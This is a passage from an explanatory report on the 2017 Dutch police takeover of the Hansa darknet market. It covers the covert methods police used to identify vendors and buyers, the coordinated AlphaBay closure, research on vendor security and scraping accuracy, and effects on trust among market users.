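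Haandrikman may have had these boxes in mind when she told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that her team had tried to change some users' behaviour "by asking for things that helped us to identify" people and money. She would not describe the team's technical tricks, because the investigation was still going on.

### Photos of the goods

A digital photo usually contains metadata, hidden information such as the time it was taken and the camera model. Phones can also add the coordinates of where it was taken. Many vendors photographed their drugs for their listings, some probably at home. Hansa automatically removed the metadata from every photo a vendor uploaded. The police changed the site to first save a copy with the metadata intact.

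The altered upload function saved metadata only from new photos. Photos already on the site had lost their metadata when vendors uploaded them, and established vendors had little reason to upload them again. The police therefore deleted every photo on the market and pretended that a hard drive had crashed, so vendors who wanted pictures in their listings had to upload them again. WIRED reports that this trick alone gave the police the coordinates of more than 50 dealers.

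At least 1,081 vendors logged in to the site during the last month, so the trick located at most about one in twenty of them. *Hansa down, this is cool* reports that very few sellers had removed the metadata themselves. Most of the others were probably safe because their cameras or phones had not recorded a location. Vendors would also have been safe if they uploaded copies of photos from which another market had already removed the metadata.

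The figure of more than 50 locations comes from the police, who have not said how many led them to a person. Coordinates show where someone took a photo, but police still have to find out who was there, which is easier at a house in the country than in a block of flats.

### The Excel file

Hansa offered vendors a downloadable file as insurance in case the market disappeared. WIRED describes it as a backup key that let a seller recover bitcoin after 90 days even if the site was down. Users called it the locktime file, after a bitcoin setting that blocks a payment until a chosen date. According to the technology site iGuRu (2017), the file contained a signature and the product, buyer, time and price of each sale, and the police replaced it with an Excel file containing a hidden image. The original was usually a plain text file, which does not contact any other computer when opened.

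The Excel version was a beacon file, a document that contacts a chosen server when someone opens it. The police added figures on turnover and sales rates, which gave vendors a reason to open it. The Daily Beast obtained a copy that seemed to belong to an American dealer. According to its article *This Is How Cops Trick Dark-Web Criminals Into Unmasking Themselves*, the file tried to contact a server in France belonging to the hosting company OVH when opened in Microsoft Office on Windows.

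The trick worked without breaking Tor. A vendor who downloads a file through the Tor browser does not reveal his location, but the browser protects only its own traffic. When he opens the file in Excel, Excel fetches the image over his ordinary internet connection, and the server records his IP address. Boekelo told WIRED that each seller's device connected to a unique web address, so police could match the IP address to an account. They could then ask the internet provider for the customer's name.

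The Daily Beast found that the file resembled a Canarytoken, a tool that companies use to learn when an intruder has opened one of their documents. Security specialists already knew the method, and some of Hansa's users recognised the danger. In late July, someone warned on Reddit against opening the file.

Boekelo said that 64 sellers fell for the trap. Vendors were safe if they opened the file offline or if their computers sent all their traffic through Tor. A vendor who used a VPN, which passes traffic through its own server, revealed only that server's address. Some of the 64 may have opened the file after Hansa closed. iGuRu notes that vendors might have turned to their saved copies then, hoping to recover money stuck on the site.

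### The money in escrow

Multisignature payment kept escrow money out of the administrators' reach, and would have kept it from the police too. According to WIRED, the police sabotaged the code to disable the feature during the market's last month.

A buyer sends payment to whatever bitcoin address the market displays. If the market displays an ordinary address of its own instead of a multisignature one, the payment goes through the same way, but the market can spend the money alone. A user could have detected the change only by checking the address against the public keys of everyone supposed to share control.

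This let the police seize bitcoin when they closed the site, which they could not otherwise have done, according to WIRED. Users kept their money if their orders had been settled and they had withdrawn everything before the closure. Payments made before the change should also have been safe from seizure, because police could not alter a bitcoin address that already required two signatures. The original locktime file would probably have been useless for later payments, since it was meant for money under shared control.

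### How carefully Hansa's vendors protected themselves

The police would have gained much less if Hansa's users had protected themselves well. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg measured how well users protected themselves. Dutch police gave them restricted access to the market's database, which had more than a hundred tables. The researchers worked on the police's premises and saw numbers in place of usernames and no private messages. To test the strength of the passwords, they gave the police a program to run and received only the results.

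The study compared experienced and new vendors but left out users who joined after the takeover, because a dealer with years of experience on AlphaBay would have looked like a beginner in Hansa's records.

Only 60.5 percent of the vendors used two-factor login, which adds a PGP check to the password. The other 684 relied on a password alone, and their passwords tended to be weaker than those of vendors with two-factor login.

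The researchers compared Hansa's passwords with Have I Been Pwned, a collection of 573 million different passwords from earlier data breaches, to find reused or common ones. They found 185 of the 1,081 known vendor passwords there, or 17 percent. Anyone trying leaked passwords could have guessed these, though a match does not prove that the vendor had used the password before, because two people can choose the same one. The test also misses passwords that a vendor reused only on other darknet markets, which would have been the most useful to the police.

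The researchers then used Chainalysis to trace where vendors sent their earnings, and could link 2,680 of 19,238 payout addresses, about 14 percent, to known services. Some of these services would not have helped an investigator, because they were mixers, which disguise the origin of bitcoin, or exchanges that did not check their customers' identities. But police can demand customer records from mainstream exchanges and from companies that hold bitcoin for their customers. The study found that 149 of the 1,451 vendors with a known payout address, about 10 percent, had money paid directly to such a firm. The real share may be higher, since Chainalysis misses some addresses.

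Vendors also made their accounts easy to connect. Of the 908 vendors known to have sold on other markets, 643 had listed the same PGP key there, according to records from the search engine Grams. Reusing a key let vendors carry their reputation from one market to the next, but it also let police who identified a vendor on Hansa find that person's accounts on other markets.

### Differences between types of vendor

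The researchers sorted vendors with latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups whose members are similar on several measures. The measures were the time between a vendor's first and last sale, whether the vendor had imported ratings from another market, and the numbers of physical and digital items sold. They tried models with one to five groups, and the five-group model fitted best.

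Vendors in the group the researchers named Novices had few sales, mostly of drugs. Drug Dealers had more sales and experience, and Drug Lords had about as much experience but sold far more. Digital Fraudsters and Cybercrime Elites mainly sold digital goods, such as stolen card details, and the Elites sold the most. The percentages below for passwords and payouts cover only vendors for whom the researchers had that information.

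| Vendor type | Number of vendors | Used two-factor login | Password found in earlier leaks | Payout sent directly to a mainstream exchange or hosted wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 988 | 54.9% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Drug Dealers | 509 | 70.5% | 13.2% | 11.3% |
| Drug Lords | 110 | 81.8% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| Digital Fraudsters | 103 | 43.7% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Cybercrime Elites | 23 | 56.5% | 13.0% | 47.8% |

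Successful drug vendors protected their accounts best. Digital Fraudsters did worst on both login measures, even though they sell hacked accounts. There were only 23 Cybercrime Elites, so one vendor changes their percentages by more than four points.

Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg suggest that drug vendors thought they were in more danger than vendors of digital goods. Drug vendors could expect more police attention and heavier sentences, and sending parcels creates evidence that digital sales do not. They also earned more, so they may have been able to pay for expert help. The researchers could not test these explanations because the database recorded what vendors did but not why.

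For money, by contrast, Drug Lords were about four times as likely as Novices to have a payout that led directly to a mainstream exchange or hosted wallet. (The study's text gives the share of Drug Lords as nearly half, but its table gives 23 of 109. Nearly half is correct for Cybercrime Elites.) Some of this difference may come from how the researchers counted, because one traceable payout was enough to put a vendor in the insecure group, and a vendor with hundreds of sales has many more payouts than a beginner. But police also need only one traceable payout, so busy vendors were more exposed.

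Buyers were much less careful than vendors. Only 3.4 percent used two-factor login, and about 31 percent of their known passwords appeared in earlier leaks. Just 12.1 percent had listed a PGP key, compared with nearly all vendors. Buyers without a listed key may still have encrypted their addresses, since that requires only the vendor's key. But few buyers seem to have been used to working with PGP, which would explain why the police obtained so many addresses by recording messages before the site encrypted them.

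### What police could learn only by running the market

An ordinary takedown would also have given the police Hansa's database if they had seized the server in a readable state. The table compares what they could read in the stored data with what they gained by controlling the live site.

| Information | In the stored database | Only through live control |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Hashes | Passwords as users typed them |
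| Delivery addresses | Those that buyers had sent in plain text | Those that buyers asked the site to encrypt, and any that vendors entered in the new boxes |
| Photos | Images without metadata | Metadata from new uploads, including coordinates |
| Vendors' internet addresses | None, because Tor hid them | Those of the 64 sellers who opened the Excel file |
| Bitcoin in escrow | A record of payments, but no power to spend multisignature funds alone | Funds from new orders that police could seize |

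Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg found that the stored records were incomplete because Hansa deleted orders after 180 days unless a vendor chose to keep them longer. WIRED, however, reports that the copied drives contained every transaction in the site's history. Dutch police recovered some of the missing orders from the administrators' old backups, but the researchers still had to reconstruct about 64 percent of all orders from customer feedback, which the site did not delete. Feedback showed the price and the rating but not the payout address, so nobody could trace the payments for many older sales.

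Police could have found some of Hansa's vendors without running the market. Its database held payout addresses, PGP keys and two-factor settings. With a seized copy, police could have traced payouts to exchanges and asked for the customers' names. That might have led them to many of the 149 vendors whose payouts went directly to mainstream companies, although some of those accounts may have belonged to people the vendors paid to collect the money.

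Police control of the live site mattered more for vendors who had handled their money carefully but trusted the site's own features. It also made the old records more useful, because if a vendor opened the Excel file in July 2017, police could connect his internet address to everything the database still held about his account, including sales from long before the takeover.

If a buyer ticked the encryption box in May, before the police altered the feature, the database stored only an encrypted message, which the police could not read without the seller's private key. If she used the box again after the change, they could read her address immediately and link it to her earlier orders. The police have not said how many of the addresses they collected came from old unencrypted messages and how many from the altered feature, so outsiders cannot tell how many buyers would have remained unidentified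 after an ordinary takedown.

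## The closure of AlphaBay and the rush of users to Hansa

The altered features could expose only people who used Hansa while the police ran it. On 5 July 2017, fifteen days after the arrests in Germany, AlphaBay went offline. Thousands of its users then opened accounts on Hansa, which the Dutch police had been preparing for.

### How the two investigations came together

The American investigation of AlphaBay and the Dutch investigation of Hansa began separately. According to WIRED, the FBI contacted the NHTCU soon after the Dutch traced Hansa's servers to Lithuania. The Americans had found one of AlphaBay's servers in the Netherlands and were close to shutting the market down. The Dutch, who were about to take over Hansa, realised that AlphaBay's users would soon need another market. Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that her team thought, "What's better than if they come to us?"

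Those users had few other large markets to move to. *Platform Criminalism* found 36 markets in May 2017. Apart from AlphaBay, one had 14 percent of all listings, and Hansa, Traderoute and Valhalla together had about 20 percent. The other 31 shared just over 5 percent.

AlphaBay was so much bigger than Hansa that even a small part of its trade would be a large increase for Hansa. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, which summarises the American court documents, reports that AlphaBay's bitcoin addresses received about $450 million between May 2015 and February 2017. Hansa's estimated sales before the takeover were $33 million.

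The Dutch police had to take over Hansa shortly before the FBI closed AlphaBay. If AlphaBay had closed first, its users would have moved to a Hansa that the real administrators still ran, and the Dutch would have had to take over a site crowded with newcomers. Waiting months after the takeover to close AlphaBay would have left the Dutch running a drug market all that time, with a growing risk that a moderator would notice. TNO's *Dark Web Solutions* confirms that the agencies planned the two actions in sequence.

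Wainwright, the head of Europol, described the planning in an interview for the Center for Cyber & Homeland Security's *Takedown of Dark Web Market Giants AlphaBay and Hansa* (2017). He compared the strategy to an old Chinese one of luring a tiger down from its mountain lair instead of attacking it there. He said the planning took months of calls and meetings at Europol. Several agencies were investigating the same markets, vendors and buyers, so Europol also had to keep them from interfering with each other.

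Ras expected the joint timing to let the police watch a much larger part of the trade and to show users that they could not escape by moving to another market.

### How investigators found and arrested Alexandre Cazes

American investigators identified AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, through names he had reused. According to Lawfare, these included the nickname Alpha02, a Hotmail address beginning "Pimp_Alex_91" and a company called EBX Technologies. Several of them also appeared on other websites, which led investigators to his real identity. Undercover officers had been buying drugs and forged licences on AlphaBay since May 2016, and these purchases supplied most of the evidence for the indictment of 1 June 2017. *The Rise and Fall of Alphabay, Part 2* (Greenberg, 2022) describes how police backed a Toyota into the front gate of Cazes's house in Bangkok on the morning of 5 July to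 draw him outside. Thai police arrested him and found his laptop open and unencrypted in the bedroom. He had logged in to AlphaBay's server as "Admin" to restart it after an outage that investigators had caused. He died in his cell on 12 July, apparently by suicide, before a hearing on his extradition to the United States.

### Why the FBI stayed silent

The FBI did not announce AlphaBay's closure or post the seizure notice that police usually put up when they close a market openly. AlphaBay's users knew only that the site was gone, along with any money they had left there. Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that the FBI wanted the closure to look like an exit scam.

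She said the aim was to do more damage to users' trust in darknet markets. Those who blamed dishonest administrators for AlphaBay's closure would think they only needed to find a better market. When they later learned that police had closed AlphaBay and had been running Hansa, they would have reason to distrust every market.

The silence probably also made vendors more likely to move to Hansa. After an announced raid, a careful vendor would have assumed that the police had AlphaBay's records, and might have stopped selling for a while or started again under a new name with a new PGP key. A vendor who believed the closure was an exit scam thought he had lost money but had no particular reason to hide. He might even have chosen Hansa for its multisignature payments, not knowing that the police had disabled them.

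The secret lasted about a week, until *The Wall Street Journal* reported that police had seized AlphaBay's servers and that Cazes was dead. WIRED writes that the news threw users into chaos and that even more of them went to Hansa.

This suggests that the exit scam story mattered less for the migration than the FBI may have expected. Some users had probably been waiting for AlphaBay to come back, as markets often go offline for a few days. The news ended that hope, but it described an ordinary takedown and so gave them no reason to suspect Hansa. The authorities still did not confirm the seizure. *Gotcha* (Roberts, 2017) reports that they waited while AlphaBay's users migrated.

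### The number of new accounts

At the peak, more than 5,000 people a day registered on Hansa. The NHTCU told WIRED that this was eight times the normal rate, which implies that a little over 600 a day normally registered.

The seized database supports this. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg counted nearly 420,000 accounts, or about 660 a day over the 634 days from Hansa's opening to the takeover. Their study left out everyone who joined after 20 June, but the police gave WIRED almost the same total, saying they had data on 420,000 users. A single week at 5,000 a day would have added 35,000 accounts, so either the police figure excludes the July newcomers or the study's figure includes some of them. In both cases, the normal rate is 600 or more a day.

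A new account on Hansa was not necessarily a new customer, since one person could open several accounts and most of the older accounts had never bought anything. People who had just lost access to AlphaBay were probably more likely to place an order than curious visitors, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

### Why the police closed registration

Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity that the police could not keep up with the orders after the newcomers arrived. The extra users could also have overloaded the servers, but he said the technical side was not the problem.

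According to WIRED, Dutch law required the police to track every transaction on the site, roughly 1,000 a day, and report it to Europol. Europol then sent information, including warnings about planned shipments, to 37 countries. By the time the operation became public, Europol had sent its partners more than 600 messages, according to the Center for Cyber & Homeland Security.

A server can easily store another thousand orders, but an officer has to read them. If each order takes five minutes to check and report, a thousand orders a day take 83 hours, which requires more than ten officers working eight-hour shifts, weekends included. If the number of orders doubles, the police need another ten officers who know the case and can keep it secret.

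The police had to process orders quickly, because a warning about a parcel was useless once the parcel had arrived. Half of the Hansa buyers who left feedback did so within about six and a half days of ordering, so police often had less than a week to find out where a package was going and have it intercepted.

The police therefore stopped accepting new users. Existing customers could keep buying, and nobody had to explain failed orders. The pause also looked like something the real administrators might have done. Some Hansa users welcomed it as a chance to teach AlphaBay's users the rules of their new market.

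Others sold their Hansa accounts on Reddit. Haandrikman had read that one went for $40 about five minutes before the police reopened registration. These sales could have confused the investigation, since the person using an account in July might not have placed its earlier orders.

WIRED says that the pause in registration lasted ten days and presents it as a response to the influx of users that followed the newspaper report. These claims conflict, because the report came out about a week after 5 July and Hansa closed on 20 July, about eight days later. Haandrikman spoke of "a few days" and said that registration had reopened before Hansa closed. So the police either paused registration before the newspaper report or paused it for less than ten days.

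The pause worked against the plan, because the Dutch police had wanted AlphaBay's users to come to Hansa and then had to turn many away when arrivals were highest. Some of them presumably went to Dream Market or another site that the police did not control.

### Orders before and during police control

Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg found 321,457 orders between 25 September 2015 and 20 June 2017, an average of 507 a day. WIRED reports about 27,000 transactions in the 27 days of police control, or about 1,000 a day, so trade seems to have roughly doubled under the police.

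But the average includes Hansa's first months, when hardly anyone used it. In the fourth month recorded in the seized database, vendors completed 273 drug orders. The monthly number reached about 5,300 in mid-2016, 14,900 at the end of that year and 23,500 in the spring of 2017. In the busiest month, vendors completed about 37,700 orders of all kinds, or roughly 1,200 a day.

That month was probably May 2017. The series numbers the months without naming them, but its last month is missing the final ten days, which fits a cut-off at the takeover on 20 June. If the busiest month was June instead, the daily rate would be slightly higher, but the month's figures would include ten days of police control.

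The number of orders placed while the police ran Hansa is also uncertain. Wainwright told the Center for Cyber & Homeland Security that the Dutch had identified more than 38,000 transactions since taking control, but WIRED's figure is 27,000.

| Period | Orders | Days | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to takeover | 321,457 | 634 | 507 |
| Busiest month before the takeover, probably May 2017 | About 37,700 | 31 | About 1,200 |
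| Police control, WIRED's figure | About 27,000 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Police control, Europol's figure | More than 38,000 | 27 to 30 | About 1,270 to 1,410 |

If WIRED's figure is right, orders fell by almost a fifth after the takeover, even though thousands of people were joining. That is hard to believe, especially as van de Laarschot and van Wegberg say that sales surged in the last month. The officers may have given WIRED a round number, 1,000 orders a day for 27 days. The database held about 35,000 completed orders from the market's final stage, which is closer to Europol's figure, though those records may be corrupt or incomplete.

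Europol's figure may be too high for this comparison if it includes orders that buyers cancelled or never paid for, which made up almost half of the orders still stored in the database. The figures from before the takeover are probably too low because they leave out deleted orders that had received no feedback.

Even by Europol's figure, orders rose only modestly. If they stayed at 1,200 a day until AlphaBay closed, Europol's total implies between 1,300 and 1,600 a day for the last two weeks. That is an increase of at most about a third, while users were opening accounts at up to eight times the usual rate. The registration pause must have held orders down, and some newcomers may have had no bitcoin left to spend after losing what they kept on AlphaBay.

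## What the collected data led to

When Dutch police closed Hansa on 20 July 2017, they had at least some data on about 420,000 users. By March 2018, according to WIRED, they had arrested about a dozen of the market's top vendors and one buyer. Most of the users were not realistic targets for arrest by Dutch police, because most of the accounts had never bought or sold anything, and most of the buyers whose addresses police obtained lived outside the Netherlands.

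### Who the 420,000 users were

Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg sorted the accounts in the seized database by what their owners had done on the market.

| Group | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors with at least one sale or review | 1,733 | 0.4% |
| Buyers with at least one purchase or review | 50,433 | 12.1% |
| Accounts that never bought or sold | 365,144 | 87.5% |
| Total | 417,310 | 100% |

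In July 2017, Frankfurt prosecutor Georg Ungefuk estimated that Hansa had a five-digit number of customers, according to DW. That estimate fits the database much better than 420,000 does. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg said they had no evidence of illegal behaviour by the inactive users.

The total is supposed to exclude everyone who joined after 20 June, but it differs by only 2,013 from the 419,323 user records that Cuevas and colleagues, who worked with the same database, counted up to 20 July. That difference is too small to account for the people who came over from AlphaBay that month, when registrations peaked at more than 5,000 a day.

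Lost records cannot account for the missing newcomers. Hansa numbered its users in sequence, and the highest user number was 432,287. Even if every lost record belonged to someone who joined after the takeover, there could have been only about 15,000 newcomers, equal to three days of registrations at the peak rate.

Neither study explains this. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg may have removed the newcomers' orders but left their accounts in the count, in which case some of the 365,144 inactive users were AlphaBay customers who arrived in July. That would explain why the two totals are so close. The influx may also have been shorter or smaller than the police said, since they are the only source for the figure of 5,000 a day.

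Dutch police announced that a figure on Hansa, probably new registrations, had risen from 1,000 to 8,000 after AlphaBay closed. WIRED also describes registrations as rising eightfold, though from a lower starting point. In early news reports, DutchNews.nl took the figure to mean transactions, and The Next Web (2017) took it to mean vendors active each day. But Hansa never had 8,000 vendors, and two weeks at 8,000 orders a day would have produced 112,000 orders, far more than any source reports.

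The database also helps explain WIRED's higher figure of 3,600 dealers. Cuevas and colleagues found 3,625 vendor accounts, but about 860 of them had never posted a listing.

### Where the addresses went

Dutch police passed about 10,000 addresses of foreign buyers to Europol, which distributed them to police forces in Europe and elsewhere. They gave more than 500 Dutch addresses to couriers and postal companies so that the companies could stop the parcels, DutchNews.nl reports.

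The total number of addresses is about a fifth of the number of buyers who had been active before the takeover. Police may have been able to locate a smaller share of those buyers, because one person can use several addresses and some must have belonged to buyers who joined after the takeover began.

Europol cannot arrest anyone, so the results depended on what each national force did with the data it received. A delivery address was a good lead but weak evidence, because anyone can order a parcel in a neighbour's name. The buyer had often used the drugs by the time a foreign force received the information. To prosecute, police usually needed more evidence, such as an intercepted parcel, drugs found in a search or an admission.

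### Visits to buyers' homes

On 15 February 2018 the DEA and Dutch police announced that officers in both countries had visited suspected opioid buyers identified from Hansa's data. The visits were "knock-and-talks", in which officers come to the door and ask the resident to speak to them voluntarily. The Americans called their part Operation Decrypt and the Dutch theirs Operation Mirum.

Dutch police told WIRED the following month that they had made about 50 such visits, to let buyers know police had identified them. By then they had arrested only one buyer, who had bought in large volumes. The DEA also hoped to gather evidence, and said the conversations could lead to search warrants, arrests and seizures. Its agents handed out leaflets in the surrounding neighbourhoods and talked to residents about the dangers of opioids and the dark web.

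The DEA did not say how many people its agents visited or how many cases followed. Dutch police made about one visit for every ten Dutch addresses on their list.

### Arrests of vendors

Police made the first arrests before the operation became public. Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity on 20 July 2017 that police had already made several fentanyl-related arrests in the Netherlands. DutchNews.nl reported that police had arrested a Dutch seller in Krimpen aan den IJssel that week.

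By March 2018 police had arrested about a dozen top vendors, and Ras said his unit planned more arrests in the following weeks. Cases continued until at least July 2019, when a Rotterdam court convicted a Hansa vendor after examining the officers' work as administrators.

The dozen sellers that Dutch police had arrested by March 2018 were less than 1 percent of the vendors who had made sales. If all of them belonged to the groups that van de Laarschot and van Wegberg called Drug Lords and Cybercrime Elites, they were about 9 percent of Hansa's biggest sellers. The Excel file alone had revealed the internet addresses of 64 sellers, at least 50 of whom Dutch police had not arrested by then. Some had probably hidden behind a VPN, and many must have lived in other countries, where other authorities decided whether to arrest them.

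### The seized bitcoin

The Next Web reported that police had seized over 1,000 bitcoin, worth more than $2 million, and transferred the money to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. WIRED later gave the amount as 1,200 bitcoin, worth about $12 million. The amounts may well be the same, since 1,200 is "over 1,000". The dollar values differ mainly because bitcoin's price rose about fivefold between the reports.

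DutchNews.nl instead linked about €2 million in bitcoin to the accounts of the seller from Krimpen aan den IJssel. One dealer could have had that much, but the sum is so close to the value of the bitcoin from Hansa that the article may have merged two items from the police announcement.

Cuevas and colleagues calculated that buyers spent $3.9 million on Hansa in March 2017. At that rate, the $2 million seized was only about two weeks of sales. Escrow could not have held much more, because it covered only open orders.

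### The two administrators

At first the public heard only about the book piracy case. The day after the arrests, the criminal police of the German state of Saxony announced in a press release, *Cybercrime-Spezialisten nehmen illegales Online-Portal vom Netz* (LKA Sachsen, 2017), that they had blocked Lul.to and that three suspects were in custody.

The Hansa case became public a month later. DW reported that prosecutors in Frankfurt accused the two administrators of abetting drug sales and weapons trafficking, as well as copyright offences. The weapons accusation is surprising because Dutch police said nobody sold weapons on Hansa, and Haandrikman said its rules forbade firearms. The investigation was expected to take up to four more months.

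In March 2018 WIRED reported that the men had been charged but that their names were still secret, because German law protects defendants' identities until trial. Any trial or verdict seems to have received little press coverage, so it is unclear whether a court ever convicted them of running Hansa.

### What researchers learned from the database

The database also gave researchers a rare chance to check their own methods. Since 2013 they had published more than 60 papers using data from darknet markets and related forums, but hardly any of the researchers had seen a market's internal records. Most relied on scraping, in which a program copies a market's public pages. They then counted each customer review as one sale and multiplied by the listed price.

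Cuevas and colleagues had scraped Hansa 17 times between late 2015 and July 2017. Three attempts failed, which left 14 copies of the site. Once they had access to the seized database, they could look up every listing, review and vendor in it and see whether their program had caught it. (Only the Dutch members of the team handled the database, on police premises. The ethics board in Delft regarded the work as outside its jurisdiction, because the Dutch Public Prosecution Service had approved it.)

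Together, the 14 copies contained 74 percent of the active vendors, 59 percent of the reviews and 51 percent of the listings. Overall, the program missed about 46 percent of what was on the market. Some pages disappeared between visits because vendors hid or deleted them. The program also had to work slowly, at about 12 pages a minute, to avoid burdening the site or alerting its operators.

The listings the program missed had fewer views than the ones it caught and were more expensive, with a median price of $66 compared with $30. The program caught about 77 percent of listings for digital goods but only about 35 percent of those for cannabis, so anyone relying on the scraped pages would have overestimated the digital share of Hansa's trade.

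The errors were larger for sales revenue. From the scraped pages, the researchers estimated Hansa's total sales at $13.1 million. A perfect scrape, capturing every review in the database, would have raised the estimate to $27.4 million. The payment records showed $50.1 million, almost four times the first estimate. To find out why the estimates were too low, the researchers examined March 2017, a month with complete order records.

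| Basis of the estimate | Sales in March 2017 |
|---|---|
| Reviews that the program had scraped | $1.18 million |
| All reviews in the database | $2.55 million |
| All orders, each counted as one item | $3.36 million |
| All orders, with the quantities bought | $3.71 million |
| All orders, with quantities and shipping | $3.85 million |

The largest loss came from pages the program missed, and the next largest from buyers who left no review. Ignoring quantities and shipping costs mattered much less.

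Many earlier studies had scraped a market only once or twice. To test how well that works, the researchers simulated markets that grew like Hansa and scraped them at different times and speeds. Even at one page per second, which real markets rarely allow, one scrape typically caught 14 percent of the market and two caught 31 percent. Scraping more often increased coverage, and spending most of the visits on popular listings raised average coverage from 67 to 77 percent in one test.

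Some researchers had tried to correct for missing pages with methods that biologists use to count animals. If two scrapes have few listings in common, there are probably many more that neither caught. Soska and Christin had used a version called the Schnabel estimator in their study of 16 markets. In the simulations, it misjudged the number of listings by 46 to 60 percent on average. Another version, the Jolly-Seber estimator, was off by 8 percent when the program scraped often and thoroughly, and by 50 percent when it scraped just as often but copied few pages each time.

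These error rates come from one market and may not apply to others. Silk Road reportedly pressed buyers much harder to leave reviews, so counting reviews there should have missed fewer sales. Scraping can still show whether a market is growing or shrinking if the share of sales it misses stays about the same. But Cuevas and colleagues warn that police who use scraped reviews to calculate a dealer's illegal income will often confiscate too little.

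The seized database was incomplete. Even with the administrators' backups, 47 percent of the order records were missing, and the researchers could estimate total sales only because the payment records were nearly complete. The database also usually kept only the latest version of each listing or profile. Weekly scrapes would have recorded up to 108 versions of each over Hansa's lifetime, showing changes in prices, encryption keys and shipping locations.

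### What an ordinary seizure would have achieved

Police did not need to run Hansa to arrest its administrators, whom they had identified months before the takeover.

Seizing the server without running the site would also have given police most of the user records, as well as the stored listings, reviews, orders and payments used in the 2022 study. Only the research on password strength needed data police recorded while running the site.

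Some of the 10,000 foreign addresses may have come from old unencrypted messages. But Afilipoaie and Shortis, summarising Europol's announcement, describe the addresses as part of what police gathered while they controlled the site.

The police probably obtained most of the addresses by running the market, though they have not confirmed this. Estimates of the orders or transactions under police control range from WIRED's 27,000 to the "more than 50,000" reported by DutchNews.nl. Before the takeover, about 65 percent of orders were for physical goods. At that rate, the month would have produced between 18,000 and 33,000 parcels, enough to account for all the addresses even if many buyers ordered more than once or encrypted their details themselves.

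Orders placed while police ran the market also gave them better evidence. When a buyer ordered in July, police could learn the address while the parcel was still in the post, intercept it and find the drugs. For an order placed in March, before the takeover, they had only a record of the purchase. If police had seized the server and closed the market instead, they would have found only the parcels already in the post that day.

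It is uncertain how much the takeover contributed to the vendors' arrests. The police have not said which vendors they found through the Excel file or the photos and which through older evidence, such as payments to bitcoin exchanges. They could also have found some by making test purchases as ordinary customers, as American officers did on AlphaBay.

The bitcoin is the clearest gain, because police could seize it only after disabling multisignature payment.

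## What the operation did to trust among vendors and buyers

Police arrested only a small share of Hansa's vendors, but they hoped to shake the trust of everyone else who used darknet markets. Researchers have since looked for this effect in the accounts vendors opened on the next market, in prices, and in what users wrote on Reddit.

### How a covert takeover was supposed to damage trust

The Hansa operation gave users more reason to suspect other markets than an ordinary takedown or exit scam would. Users judge a market by whether it stays online, pays out earnings and settles disputes fairly, and Hansa had done all this under police control. If officers could run it for a month without anyone noticing, they might also be running the market that users moved to next.

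In theory, losing trust in markets could make people stop trading. Suppose a buyer values an online order at $20 more than a purchase from a local dealer, and expects to lose $2,000 if police identify her. Ordering is worthwhile as long as she puts the risk below 1 percent per order. An ordinary takedown might leave her estimate for the next market at half a percent, while the news about Hansa might raise it to 2 percent. But she could bring the risk back down by encrypting her address herself, so she might trust markets less and still buy from them.

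A vendor has a harder choice because both his customers and the police can recognise him on another market by his name and PGP key. If he changes both, the police lose track of him, but so do his customers, and he gives up whatever his reputation was worth.

### What a vendor's name and PGP key are worth

Until March 2015, Evolution and its rival Agora had over 90 percent of darknet market trade between them. When Evolution's operators shut it down in an exit scam that month, many of its vendors moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) used PGP keys to match the new accounts to the old ones and tracked the vendors' prices to estimate the effect of losing their ratings.

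Prices fell gradually, by an average of up to 9 percent after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after about three months, which is about as long as a new vendor needs to build up a high rating. The average vendor lost about $4,800 in revenue. Eschenbaum and Liebert also calculated that an established vendor earned $1,650 more a week than they would have with a beginner's rating.

Those vendors had kept their PGP keys, so old customers could still recognise them. A vendor who also replaced his key would probably have lost more. Still, if a good vendor can rebuild his rating in three months, starting over is expensive but unlikely to ruin him.

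Vendors with better reputations also tend to have longer careers. Cuevas and Christin (2024) studied vendors on eight markets, including Hansa and AlphaBay, in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* They used a Cox regression to estimate how a vendor's characteristics relate to the risk that he makes his last sale in any given week. On Hansa, each extra point in a vendor's average rating, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 50 percent lower risk. Vendors who had also sold on another market had a 40 percent lower risk. On AlphaBay, the reductions were 33 and 32 percent. The link with ratings was statistically significant on seven of the eight markets.

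These are correlations, so a vendor who starts over may keep some of the advantage. Experienced vendors may last longer because they know how to pack parcels and keep customers happy, and they can still do both under a new name.

Ratings were also poor at predicting which vendors would leave within the next three months. Early sales predicted future earnings much better than ratings did. Adding ratings to a model that already included early sales barely improved its predictions, partly because vendors with many sales usually have many reviews.

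Cuevas and Christin also estimated the cost of attacking a single vendor's reputation with bad reviews. They calculated that lowering the average rating of one of the largest vendors on Nemesis, a market they observed in 2022 and 2023, by one point would cost about $2,300, the price of 254 orders of his cheapest product. This would be far cheaper than running a market for a month, but it would give buyers no reason to distrust any other vendor.

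### The vendors who moved to Dream Market

Dream Market became the largest darknet market after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) uses daily copies of its forum, collected since 2014, that show when each user joined and whether they were a vendor. About 20 people a day registered in the first half of 2017. From July, more than 60 a day registered, and on some days as many as 180.

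Between 1 July and 1 September, 220 new vendors registered. The researchers looked up each one on the search engine Grams to see where they had sold before and whether they had changed their name or PGP key. TNO had published a first version of the study in August 2017, covering vendors who registered up to 15 August.

| | First version, August 2017 | Final version, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **All new vendors** | **195** | **220** |
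| No known past | 40% | 40% |
| From AlphaBay only | 50% | 50% |
| From Hansa only | 1% | 2% |
| From both | 9% | 8% |
| **Vendors with a known past** | **117** | **131** |
| Changed nothing | 54% | 66% |
| Changed only the PGP key | 26% | 20% |
| Changed only the name | 14% | 8% |
| Changed both | 6% | 6% |

(The text of the final version gives 40 percent for AlphaBay, but its chart shows 50 percent, and only that figure fits the total of 131.)

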